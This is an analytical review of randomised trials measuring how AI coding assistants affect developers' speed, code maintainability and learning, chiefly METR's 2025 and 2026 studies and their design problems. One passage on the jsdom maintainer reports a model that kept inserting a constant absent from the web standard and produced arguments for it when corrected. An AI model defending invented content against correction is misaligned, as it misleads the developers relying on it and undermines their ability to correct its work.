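The interviews also suggest that AI helped more with unfamiliar work. A developer who had never worked with Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change, thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another learned from Cursor about a helper function in their own project. But a developer who maintained a very specialised part of the code saw "no way agent mode can do better than me" there. In *Using AI in the development of stdlib*, Burckhardt, one of the trial's two participants from that project, writes that he most welcomed AI's help when it supplied the syntax of a command-line tool he uses so rarely that he has to look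 it up every time.

This is probably the best-supported explanation of the slowdown, because it draws on both ratings made before random assignment and interviews given afterwards, which have different weaknesses. The evidence is still moderate, as the researchers say. With only half the issues, the two subgroups would have to differ by around 55% for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. Familiarity was also not randomly assigned. The issues developers knew best may have been in the most intricate parts of the code, where AI would struggle whoever was using it.

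A second rating, meant to support the first, is confusing. Developers rated from 1 to 3 how much they would need to look things up. The instructions defined 1 as needing extensive documentation and 3 as being able to work from memory, yet Becker and colleagues write that they treated 1 and 2 as *low* needs and 3 as *high*. Reinhart's guide to the public data also describes 3 as needing many resources. Becker and colleagues report a larger slowdown where needs were low, which fits the familiarity explanation. But if they grouped the ratings as they describe, the result is reversed, and AI slowed developers more when they had to look things up. The discrepancy may only be a wording error, but until someone checks, the familiarity explanation has to rest on the first rating.

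### Issues that grew

Developers disagreed about whether AI had led them to do more on each issue. One said that without AI they would not have put so much effort into getting the Python tooling right, and another made tedious changes they might otherwise have skipped. A third said "the scope is not variable" because they knew from experience how each change should look.

It is unclear whether developers took longer with AI because their tasks grew in scope. Those who reported such growth were slowed less than the rest, which suggests otherwise. But developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, though this difference may be due to chance.

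That figure could also help explain the gap between belief and measurement. Suppose the developers were right that AI saved them 20% of the time on any given piece of work, but they did 47% more work on each issue. Each issue would then take 0.80 × 1.47, or 1.18 times as long as without AI, which is almost exactly the measured slowdown. When asked how much time AI had saved, a developer who had finished a larger version of an issue might also think of how long that larger version would have taken by hand. The developer's estimate could then be correct, even though the trial measured the difference in time per issue with and without AI.

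The close match is probably a coincidence, because lines of code are a poor measure of work. But if issues grew even modestly with AI, developers misjudged its effect by less than 39 percentage points. Asking them whether their issues had grown could not settle this, because they would again have to imagine what they would have done without AI.

### One developer's hours in Cursor

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, suspected that the trial's results mainly reflected a steep learning curve. More than half of the developers had never used Cursor before. When the researchers grouped issues by the developer's hours of Cursor experience at the time, more experience made no clear difference to the slowdown up to 50 hours, but above 50 hours, issues took roughly 25% less time with AI.

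Only one developer had reported more than 50 hours of Cursor use. After the paper appeared online, a second developer corrected their earlier answer, telling the researchers they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down. Adding their issues to the most experienced group changes the effect from a time saving of about 25% to about zero. The researchers kept the original graph to treat all developers' answers the same way, and put the correction in a footnote.

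The most quoted sign of a learning curve depended on one survey answer and disappeared when that answer was corrected. Nobody knows whether other developers also misremembered their hours and never corrected them. The remaining evidence gives little support for a learning curve. AI slowed developers who had used Cursor before the trial about as much as those who had not, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI-allowed issues made little difference. None of this rules out skills that take hundreds of hours to learn.

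Nate Rush, who led the trial with Joel Becker, replied to Willison that inexperience with AI tools does not explain why this trial came out differently, because earlier trials had found time savings among developers with no more experience of their tools. He added that before the result was known, most outside reviewers had worried only about whether developers could write good prompts, and over 90% of the developers already had reasonable practice at that. Rush also pointed out that very experienced users are difficult to test because they may have become worse at working without AI, which would make AI look more useful even if it had not improved.

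Rush guessed that several causes had combined. He warned that because the result is surprising, readers tend to settle on the one factor that fits their own experience.

### Less time or less effort

The simplest explanation for why developers still believed they had saved time after weeks of work is that they misjudged how long the work took. Burckhardt was among those who estimated a saving of 20% to 30% in the exit interview, but he later doubted it. He suggests that people remember watching an agent build a working tool in seconds better than the many small delays from checking and correcting its code, so when asked for an overall impression they recall mostly the successes.

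Developers had logged the time for every issue, but they could not look up how long the AI-allowed issues would have taken without AI. Comparing their logs with their forecasts would have given them a hint, because AI-allowed issues overran the forecasts by much more than issues where AI was not allowed. With about 15 issues per developer, though, the pattern would have been hard to see.

The developers may instead have noticed that the work was easier and taken this as a sign that it was faster. Some of their comments fit this explanation. One said that issues "felt like less effort" with AI, and another had not really thought about some of the problems, though a third noticed no difference. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which surveyed developers at two points in time, a participant asked about productivity described dull mechanical tasks as "10x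 less effort". Others in the same survey complained of time lost to repeated prompting and wrong output, so AI can make work easier and still lose developers time.

Some physical evidence also suggests that AI makes programming less demanding. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) measured students' brain waves, eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance while they programmed with and without AI. On the first task, the ratio of two kinds of brain wave suggested that students with AI were less mentally engaged. On the second task that difference disappeared, but students with AI blinked more, which can also be a sign of lower mental load. Most of the other measures showed no difference, and having AI explained only a small part of the variation in any measure. The students were also not experts working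 on their own projects, and lower engagement doesn't necessarily make people misjudge how long a task took.

METR's participants rated the effort of every issue, so METR could have tested whether ease explains their error. Ease would be a good candidate if AI-allowed issues took longer but got lower effort ratings. Becker and colleagues instead discuss ease using interviews and continued use of Cursor, and they list trading speed for ease as a possible cause whose role is unclear. The effort ratings are not among the variables that Reinhart lists in the public data.

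Developers may also have benefited from AI in ways other than speed. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, and the researchers doubt that mistaken beliefs about speed can fully explain this. Other engineers have liked an AI tool without believing that it saved them much time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers and found that 86% were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, although about 60% thought it saved them less than an hour. Nearly 400 were very satisfied with a saving of 30 minutes a week. Burelli and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2022 experiment by Vaithilingam and colleagues, in which Copilot improved neither speed nor success but 79% of participants preferred to have it.

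The 69% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. People who wrongly believe that a tool saves them a fifth of their time will also keep using it. Others may have kept Cursor for new projects, where it could have helped more, or because they expected the models to improve. The figure could also understate how many developers kept using AI, since some who dropped Cursor may have switched to another AI tool, as Burckhardt did with Claude Code.

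Another explanation is that AI's effect varies a lot between settings. A reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumed that it varies about as much as the effects of treatments in medical or economic trials. It found only a 66% to 79% probability that AI slowed developers down on average across settings. This variation may help explain why people in different workplaces report such different experiences, but it can't explain the gap between beliefs and measurements inside the trial, because both concerned the same people and the same issues.

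### What one maintainer's account can establish

Another participant published a detailed account of working on jsdom, a JavaScript project that imitates much of a web browser. This developer had maintained the project since 2012 and was its only active maintainer. Over five weeks in March and April 2025, they completed 19 tasks in about 31 hours, mostly using Cursor's agent, and wrote a report on each.

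Two of the developer's AI-allowed issues took far longer than forecast. Finding out why some tests were so slow took more than four hours instead of 30 minutes, and writing a large number of tests took more than four hours instead of one. Together, the two issues used up over a quarter of the developer's time in the trial. The developer could not tell whether AI was to blame, despite having done the work, knowing the code better than anyone and having it all on video. They wondered whether the random assignment had happened to allow AI on two slow issues, and whether those issues might have taken even longer by hand. They concluded that the average over many issues was a better guide than their own results.

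The account is much more useful on what the AI did. When writing tests, the agent did not follow conventions that were plain from neighbouring files, so the developer had to keep checking and rewriting the prompt. Once the prompt was good enough, the agent produced three or four correct tests in a row before going wrong again. On another issue, a model kept trying to add a constant that does not exist in the official web standard, and generated arguments for it when corrected. The developer saw these events, and the reports and recordings could confirm them. They are concrete examples of the low reliability the researchers found, and they would help someone trying to improve the tool.

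They don't show how common such events were. Burckhardt, who worked on another very large JavaScript project with the same editor in the same months, was impressed by how well the AI followed his project's very specific conventions. Both descriptions may well be accurate, but a reader who had seen only one would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other project.

The jsdom developer wrote that AI had felt helpful but had probably slowed the work down. Coaxing the agent into doing a repetitive job had become a kind of game, which he found more fun than typing out the code. This fits the idea that developers mistake enjoyment for speed. But he wrote this after METR had published the slowdown, and Burckhardt's doubts also date from after publication. Because both men already knew the result, neither account can count as independent confirmation of it. The notes that participants made on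 each issue, before anyone knew the trial's outcome, are better evidence of what they thought at the time.

Both accounts also describe how the trial worked in practice, which the times alone don't show. Burckhardt admits that he may have been too eager to use AI wherever the rules allowed it, partly because he wanted to learn Cursor. Developers who said they had experimented or used as much AI as possible were slowed somewhat more than those who had used it normally, though the researchers consider the difference unclear. Burckhardt and the jsdom developer also both worked on one issue at a time and watched the agent while it ran, which Burckhardt blames on the recording and time tracking. He now hands a task to an agent and does something else until it finishes, so he need not lose half an hour when the agent wastes that long.

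## When developers refuse the control group

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to find out how the effect of AI had changed since its first, in which tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. Six months later, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new data were unreliable and that METR would redesign the experiment. Their main reason was that more and more developers did not want to do half of their work without AI.

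The follow-up kept most of the original design, including the random assignment of each task. Ten of the 16 original developers came back and 47 new ones joined, with a median of ten years' experience. They supplied data on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, the online folders that hold a project's code. The new developers' projects were more varied, and some were smaller or recently started. METR paid $50 an hour, down from $150.

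| Developers | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Follow-up, 10 returning | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Follow-up, 47 new | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR (2026) writes the follow-up's results as speedups of −18% and −4%, which is confusing because the minus signs refer to a reduction in time. The blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) criticizes online claims that the new trial showed an 18% boost in productivity. Taking 18% less time per task would mean getting 22% more done per hour. But the 18% estimate covers only the ten returning developers, its interval includes zero, and METR doesn't trust it.

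The gap between returning and new developers is only about one standard error, so it may well be chance. The change from 19% more time to 18% less is a little over two standard errors, which is harder to put down to chance. Better tools are the obvious explanation, but the 18% also comes only from the developers who agreed to return for a third of the pay. They had reason to know by then that AI had slowed developers down in the first trial, and may have used it more selectively. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* assumes that the effect of AI varies a lot between settings, and estimates that repeats of the first trial could give anything from 55% less time to 193% more, even if AI did not improve. Results from ten of the same developers should vary less than that, but the estimate is still a good reason not to treat the two trials as points on a trend line.

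METR nevertheless thinks that AI was probably saving developers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this on conversations with participants and on the direction in which it thinks the data are biased, and it calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is less cautious, saying the same data suggest that newer models cause "material acceleration". The more cautious wording is better, because both intervals include zero.

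### Developers who stay away

One of the original developers was torn when invited to take part again. They wanted to help update the evidence, but said "I really like using AI!" METR thinks developers were reluctant mainly because they had higher expectations of AI, and that the lower pay probably added to their reluctance.

The two causes work together. Suppose a developer would do the same tasks anyway and values an hour of free time at $100. Each task takes one hour with AI. If the developer believes it would take two hours without AI, doing one task in each condition would earn $150 for three hours at the new rate of $50 an hour. Only one of those hours is extra work, so the offer is worth accepting. A developer who believes the task would take five hours without AI would get $300 for four extra hours, and should refuse. The break-even point is a task believed to take three hours without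 AI. At the old rate of $150 an hour, both developers would gain by taking part, because METR would pay more for every extra hour than they think it is worth. So a pay cut drives away the developers who expect the most from AI.

Losing these enthusiasts biases the estimate if they gain more from AI than sceptics do, even if both groups exaggerate. Developers in the first trial misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points, so a developer's belief that AI makes them five times as fast is poor evidence that it does. If enthusiasm were unrelated to actual benefit, METR would have lost participants but its estimate would still be sound. Enthusiasts probably do gain more, though, since people who get good results from a tool have more reason to grow attached to it. If so, the trial understates the benefit for developers in general and provides the least information about the heaviest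 users of AI, in whom METR is particularly interested.

### Tasks that never reach the lottery

Developers who did join could still leave out the tasks they most wanted to use AI for. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

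Take 100 tasks that each last one hour without AI. On 60 of them AI saves 5% of the time, and on the other 40 it saves 60%. The true average saving is

(60 × 5% + 40 × 60%) ÷ 100 = 27%

If developers withhold all 40 tasks with large savings, the researchers randomize only the other 60 and find a saving of 5%. Their comparison is fair for those 60 tasks.

The damage depends heavily on how much developers hold back:

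| Tasks withheld, out of the 40 with large savings | Tasks in the trial | Saving the researchers find |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 27% |
| 10 | 90 | 23% |
| 20 | 80 | 19% |
| All 40 | 60 | 5% |

METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. A developer who withheld one task in twenty counts the same as one who withheld half. METR believes that withholding affected only a minority of tasks, which would put the trial nearer the top of this table than the bottom, but nobody counted the withheld tasks.

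Withheld tasks may also be unusually long. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. The total falls from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%, but if the developer withholds the long task, the trial shows no saving. The 47% is only right if the developer would have spent 20 hours on that task by hand. Some participants told METR that they now choose different kinds of work because agents are good at it. If the developer would have skipped the long task without AI, then AI didn't save them 18 hours of work. Withholding such tasks therefore makes the trial understate the speed gain on the work developers do now, but counting them in full would overstate the value gain.

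### Unfinished tasks and unequal results

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of their AI-disallowed tasks. This does less harm than withholding tasks if the abandoned ones are simply those where AI helps most. Similar tasks in the AI-allowed condition are still in the data, with their short times, and the remaining AI-disallowed tasks can represent the abandoned ones as long as both would overrun their forecasts by a similar amount. The results are biased when developers give up on AI-disallowed tasks that prove harder than they forecast, which makes AI look less useful than it is.

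The developer who finished no AI-disallowed tasks has times on only one side of the comparison, so their tendency to finish later or earlier than they forecast can be mistaken for an effect of AI. Excluding them avoids this bias but removes someone who probably relies heavily on AI. Researchers could keep everyone by counting abandoned tasks as unfinished, as GitHub could have done in its trial.

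Developers also told METR that the finished work differed between conditions, for example in code quality or in how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. Completion times therefore understate AI's benefit if developers use it to add tests they would otherwise skip, and overstate it if they accept sloppier code from it. METR does not say which was more common.

### Timing one developer with several agents

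By late 2025, some developers would start an agent, do something unrelated and come back later. They found it hard to say how long such a task had taken, and memory is only part of the difficulty.

Suppose a developer has three similar tasks that would each take an hour by hand. The developer gives each one to an agent, and all three are done an hour later. The developer spent 15 minutes of that hour on each task and the other 15 minutes switching between them and waiting.

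| What the developer logs for each task | Logged time | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|
| Time from start to finish | 60 minutes | None |
| Time spent attending to the task | 15 minutes | 75% |
| An equal share of the hour | 20 minutes | 67% |

An employer who pays for the hour would want the last row of the table. Developers who log the whole hour for each of three tasks make AI look useless. Those who log only the time they spend attending to each task make it look slightly too good, because they leave out the time spent switching between tasks. If developers follow different rules, the average has no clear meaning. Running agents in parallel can also distort the control condition, because a developer who works by hand on an AI-disallowed task while an agent runs in another window will keep getting interrupted, which slows the manual work and makes AI look better.

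Researchers could assign whole days, rather than single tasks, to a condition, so that nobody has to divide an hour between tasks. But then they would have to compare how much developers got done in a day, which would bring back the difficulties of counting output that the original design was meant to avoid.

METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound on the true effect for these developers. Refusal and withholding, which METR judged the worst problems, probably push the estimate down. But timing and quality could push it either way, and the estimate is also subject to chance, so none of the published percentages is a guaranteed minimum.

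### Searching the data for the missing benefit

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the independent writer TFD (2026) used METR's published data to examine how large the missing benefit might be. TFD first estimated the effect for all developers together, which METR had not done, and found that tasks took 6% less time with AI allowed. Averaging METR's two estimates, weighted by their precision, gives the same 6%, with an interval from about 16% less time to 5% more.

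TFD then split the tasks by the forecasts developers had made before the lottery. The estimated saving was 12% on tasks where they had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Because a typical participant contributed only about 14 tasks, TFD compared developers using a hierarchical model, which pulls each individual estimate towards the average. The largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%.

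We would expect these differences if developers can tell where AI helps, but they are weak evidence of that ability. TFD reports no uncertainty for them. With a standard error of about six points for the overall effect, the standard error for a difference between two sets of tasks is at least 12 points, so a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance. TFD also tried different ways of splitting the tasks and deliberately chose one that produced a larger gap, to see how big the effect of selection might be. A threshold of one hour also favours long tasks. A ten-hour task that a developer expected to finish in nine hours passes it, while a one-hour task expected to take five minutes doesn't.

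The last step is a rough adjustment for what is missing. TFD assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers are absent, that the absent tasks have savings seven points higher, and that the absent developers all resemble the one who gained most:

- Average over present and absent tasks: (6% + 13%) ÷ 2 = 9.5%
- The same for a developer at the top of the range: (25% + 32%) ÷ 2 = 28.5%
- Average over present and absent developers: (9.5% + 28.5%) ÷ 2 = 19%

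TFD gives the result as 20%, presumably from unrounded figures, and stresses that it is not a best guess. The assumptions are generous in one way, because METR thinks fewer than half of the developers and tasks are missing. But they could still be too low, because they estimate the missing savings from developers who agreed to take part and tasks they agreed to submit. The developer who held back tasks that went from 20 hours to two was reporting a 90% saving, and there is no way to check that from the data. The exercise is most useful for showing that a modest measured effect can easily coexist with a much larger true one.

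### Higher pay and shorter trials

METR lists higher pay as a possible remedy. In the example above, a rate of $150 an hour would bring back every developer who values an hour at $100. But if 800 tasks take two hours each, the average in the first trial, the total paid to developers would rise from $80,000 to $240,000. Higher pay would also do little to stop developers from withholding tasks. They earn the same rate for whichever tasks they submit, so they can take the higher pay and still keep their favourite tasks out of the trial to use AI on them. METR could instead draw tasks from each project's public list of issues, but about half of the issues in the first trial existed only on lists that developers wrote for the trial.

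METR also suggests shorter, more intense experiments, on the theory that developers will accept working without AI for a few days. Shorter trials also make it easier to check that participants follow the rules. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested measures such as lending participants locked-down laptops, blocking AI sites on the network, and offering an amnesty afterwards so that people who cheated can admit it without losing their pay. A short trial also leaves less time for the AI system to change. However, developers who choose their own work can postpone the tasks they want AI for until the trial ends. Withholding may therefore affect short trials of live tasks more than long ones, unless the researchers fix the list of tasks beforehand.

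A trial from July and August 2026 avoids this by giving participants set tasks on a single day. According to its registry entry, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, employees of a large IT services firm based in India worked for two blocks of three and a half hours, with seven features to add to an internal application in each block. The researchers randomly assigned them to no AI, to GitHub Copilot with only Anthropic's small Haiku model, or to Copilot with the stronger Sonnet and Opus models as well. Automatic tests that participants could not see graded the code. Nobody had ever published the application's source code online, so the models could not have learned it from the web, as they might have with GitHub's toy web server.

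This is a strong design for its purpose. Participants can't withhold tasks, the researchers don't rely on anyone's memory, and participants only have to give up AI for a day. The third condition also lets the researchers test whether a better model helps more, which they couldn't do by only comparing work with and without AI. But 14 tasks in seven hours leaves half an hour for each, and the tasks METR's developers refused to do without AI were much longer.

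### Set tasks and weaker AI as the control

When researchers set the tasks, their choice can determine the result. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with tools that turn written prompts into designs. Product managers with AI finished the tasks in 35% less time, a saving of about 23 minutes. Professional designers saved 17%, all of it on one task. In another of the paper's analyses, the designers' saving was 8% and could have been due to chance.

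Set tasks also don't stop people from refusing to work without AI. One answer is to give the control group a weaker AI tool. *(Im)Paired Programming* randomly assigned 54 computer science students either an agent that edited their code directly or a chatbot that helped only with syntax. The chatbot could not see the student's code and wrote no more than five lines at a time. The researchers chose this control partly because students told to use no AI might open ChatGPT anyway. Everyone had up to 50 minutes to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page, and a language model graded the result against 15 rules hidden from the students. Those with the agent met more of the rules and finished sooner.

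The students probably had less reason to cheat than they would have had with no help at all, but the comparison now measures only what an agent adds to syntax help. The agent's advantage over no AI would be larger than the measured one if the chatbot was useful, and smaller if its refusals mainly annoyed people. For this reason, researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended stating exactly which tools the AI replaces, since fewer and fewer workplaces are without AI.

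METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had a capable model. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a language model (training it further) run as fast as possible. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which METR calls a speed-up of 1.8 times.

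Limiting active human time avoids some of the confusion over parallel work, and using a single task leaves developers no other tasks to withhold. But the ratio of 1.8 comes from only that task, and it is sensitive to how progress slows. If the Opus group had found most of its improvements by the fifth hour and gained very little afterwards, even a slight advantage in performance would let the Fable group match the Opus group's final result hours earlier. Comparing the groups at several levels of performance would show whether the ratio holds throughout.

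The pilot also doesn't measure how either model compares with no AI. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a proposal for cheaper experiments, suggests routinely comparing each generation of models with the next. Its rough estimate is $10,000 per model for 50 tasks of about an hour each. In principle, researchers could then multiply the results. If one generation makes people 1.5 times as fast and the next makes them 1.8 times as fast again, the combined speedup is 2.7 times. This only works if the tasks stay relevant, and the proposal notes that engineers stop doing by hand what a new model automates and move on to other work. AI companies also train their models on the kind of clear, checkable tasks that suit such experiments, so the measured gains are likely to exceed those in ordinary work.

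One option in the same proposal is to reuse old records of how long tasks took people before they had AI. Researchers then wouldn't need to find developers willing to work without AI for the control group. But people wouldn't be randomly assigned to the two groups, so differences in skill or motivation between the earlier developers and today's participants would be mistaken for effects of AI. The recorded tasks are also becoming outdated, and AI agents can now do many of them without human help.

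### Assigning people, and offering AI to those without it

METR also lists the option of assigning each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none. Developers would then have less reason to choose tasks based on whether they might have to do them without AI. But METR expects more developers to refuse to take part under this design. That seems right, because someone who won't give up AI for half of their tasks is unlikely to accept an even chance of giving it up for all of them. Those who do accept can still leave once they learn which group they are in, and the group without AI would lose more people.

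The estimate would also be less precise. If working times vary between developers by half the average, as in Prechelt's collection of experiments, splitting 57 people into two groups gives a margin of error of about 26 percentage points. Good forecasts of task length would reduce that margin, but the follow-up's was only about ten points.

Refusal is much less of a problem when random assignment gives people a tool they don't already use. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes such a trial among researchers who write code to analyse data. Starting in March 2026, the company recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents, gave a random 400 of them two months of free access to its own agent, Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post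 more papers.

The control group lost nothing by taking part, but its members could still use AI. In the group with access, 42% used AI for analysis, compared to 35% of the control group. For data cleaning the figures were 34% and 25%, and for checking the robustness of results 39% and 28%. Dividing the 14% by the difference in use of about ten points, as in the company trials of Copilot, would imply that AI more than doubles the number of projects people start, which is hard to believe. The division is also valid only if free access didn't lead people who already used AI to use it more or switch to a better tool, and it probably did. The 14% is best read as the effect of offering access at a time when agents were spreading anyway. Regular use among the quantitative social scientists in the surveys rose from 20% to 40% between March and October.

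The trial's results apply to late adopters, the opposite of the people METR was missing. Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had taken up agents on their own. These researchers produced more research than those who had not, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the agents from the effect of whatever led them to adopt early. Software developers who have never used an agent are becoming scarcer and less typical.

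More projects without more papers could mean that six months is too short to finish a paper, or that AI speeds up the start of research more than the rest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar pattern in software in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), though without a lottery. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not rise. They attribute this to the human work still needed to turn code into a finished product. METR's trials measured time per task, which would miss such a bottleneck even if every developer took part and submitted every task.

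Researchers get another chance to randomise developers who already use AI when a new tool is introduced. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that companies often can't give a product to everyone at once, so varying who gets it first is little trouble for them. Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and Copilot's command-line agent in early 2026 would have been large enough for a very precise trial. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers during that period in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, but had to work without random assignment. If Microsoft had randomised the order, the engineers still waiting could have kept their existing AI tools, and few would have had a reason to refuse.

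## Trials that measured maintainability, security and learning

Most of the trials so far stop measuring when the developer finishes the task. A program written in half the time can pass its tests and still be hard to change, vulnerable to attack, or poorly understood by the developer who submitted it. These problems appear later and often affect someone else. Benefits can also appear later, such as clearer code for the next developer. Wittig and colleagues counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the literature, while a typical study used about five, so any one trial covers only a small part of what AI might change. Researchers who want to measure the later effects have to design their trials differently.

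### Handing the code to someone else

Maintainability is how easily developers can change a program later. *Echoes of AI* measured it by having one group of developers add a feature to a program, with or without AI, and a second group extend the resulting code without AI. The program was a small Java web application for finding recipes, about 2,500 lines long. The trial ran from October 2024 to January 2025 with volunteers, over 90% of them professional developers. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2024) had published the design in *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* before collecting any data.

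The handover allows a kind of blinding. Developers who use an assistant always know it, but their successors receive only code, and the researchers needn't reveal how it was made. Successors' opinions of AI then can't easily affect how hard they try. The blinding was imperfect because the call for volunteers had said that the experiment was about AI assistants, and some of the code contained hints of AI use. Of the original developers with AI, 79% added comments, compared to 54% of those without it, and one developer with AI submitted 10,788 new lines.

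The researchers randomly assigned successors to programs, but they did not randomly assign the original developers to work with or without AI. Original developers in the AI group had to say that they habitually used AI and preferred working with it. Letting people keep their habits makes them less likely to break the rules, but it also left the AI group with more Java beginners. The AI group's median time was 30.7% shorter, a result the researchers rightly call observational.

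This also limits what the random assignment of successors can show. It prevents one group of successors from having better programmers, but the two sets of programs may still differ in ways unrelated to AI use. Suppose people who like AI write tidier code than others, even without an assistant. Their successors would finish sooner, and the assistant would appear to be the reason. The researchers adjusted for the original developers' Java skill and AI habits, but couldn't adjust for differences they had not recorded. To rule these out, they would have needed to randomly assign both who used AI and who inherited which program.

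| Outcome for the 75 successors | Code made with AI | Code made without AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 (−90 to +38) |
| CodeHealth score, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median share of lines covered by tests | 70% | 70% | 0 (−1 to +1 point) |
| Own rating of productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.1 (−0.4 to +0.1) |

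CodeHealth is an automatic score that falls when code contains patterns known to make it hard to follow. CodeScene, the company that sells CodeHealth, employs the lead researcher.

None of these differences is distinguishable from chance. The researchers had planned for 128 successors but had only 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation) and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. They accept that the trial is evidence only against large effects.

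Smaller effects could still matter, because developers change the same code many times. If a feature takes three hours by hand and AI shortens that by 30.7%, it saves 55 minutes. The successors' interval includes both a saving of 90 minutes and an extra 38 minutes for each later change. Two changes that each took 38 minutes longer would more than cancel the initial saving.

The successors spent much of their time on work that had little to do with the code they inherited. They had to set up their own computers, many had not used these Java tools for years, and they disagreed about how much tidying up was expected. One successor needed fewer than ten lines of code, while another worked for 13 hours. If preparation takes 100 of 150 minutes, code that is 30% harder to change adds only 15 minutes, or 10%, to the total.

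Although the trial was built around a measured outcome, much of its timing data was self-reported. Nearly half of the 151 people who finished a task did not do so in one sitting, so the software's timestamps could not be used for them. The researchers asked for estimates to the nearest half hour and used 67 of these in place of timestamps.

*Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?* extends the two-stage design to coding agents. It compares work on the same follow-up task when an agent wrote the earlier change and when a human did. The comparison covers code written by agents, not code that developers wrote with an assistant's help.

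### A quiz straight after the task

A developer may also finish a task without learning from it. Shen and Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) with 52 programmers recruited through a crowd-working platform. All had used Python for over a year, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The researchers randomly assigned 26 programmers to each condition.

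Participants had up to 35 minutes for two exercises: writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and writing a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. The treatment group had a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Both groups then took a 14-question quiz without AI, which tested whether they could find errors, read code and explain the library's concepts.

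The groups took about the same time, 23 minutes with AI and 25 without it (p = 0.39), but those with AI scored about 50% on the quiz and those without it about 65% (p = 0.01). The paper and Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, both give the gap as 17%. The reported difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is 15 percentage points. A rough calculation from the published effect size gives a confidence interval of 4 to 27 percentage points. This is good evidence that people learned less with the assistant, but the interval is too wide to show whether they learned slightly less or much less.

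The control group scored higher even though four of its members ran out of time before finishing the second exercise and everyone with AI finished both, so unequal practice doesn't explain the gap. The result may apply beyond beginners, because more than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior.

Before the main trial, Shen and Tamkin ran four pilots. In the first, 35% of the control group used AI against the rules. After stricter warnings, 25% still did. The researchers then switched to another platform where they could record participants' screens, and the recordings showed no further cheating.

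Cheating can distort the results of a trial of learning more than those of a trial of speed, where it usually just shrinks the measured effect. Participants who use AI on the quiz can score high without having learned anything, so their scores no longer measure learning.

In the last pilot, AI saved time (p = 0.03), and 90% of the treatment group finished both exercises, compared to 60% of the control group. The recordings showed people without AI struggling with ordinary Python, such as how to format text. Shen and Tamkin wanted to test learning of Trio, so they added hints about Python for the main trial, which found no clear time saving. The pilot had only 20 people, so the difference between its result and the main trial's could be due to chance. But the hints also removed a difficulty that AI had probably been solving, so the main trial is a poor guide to how much time AI saves at work,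 where developers don't get such hints.

*Opinionated Read*, a critical review of the paper, criticizes it for omitting the instructions that set up the assistant and the full list of quiz questions. Without the instructions, the result is harder to interpret as well as to repeat, because an assistant that explains its code without being asked may teach more than one that only provides the code.

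### Why some participants learned more

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the participants with AI by how they had used it.

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find errors or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
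| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, slightly above the control group, and the 12 in the first three averaged 33%. Anthropic says that the analysis doesn't establish a causal link, so these averages don't show that developers lose nothing if they ask AI for explanations. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that the patterns in the last three rows "preserve learning outcomes".

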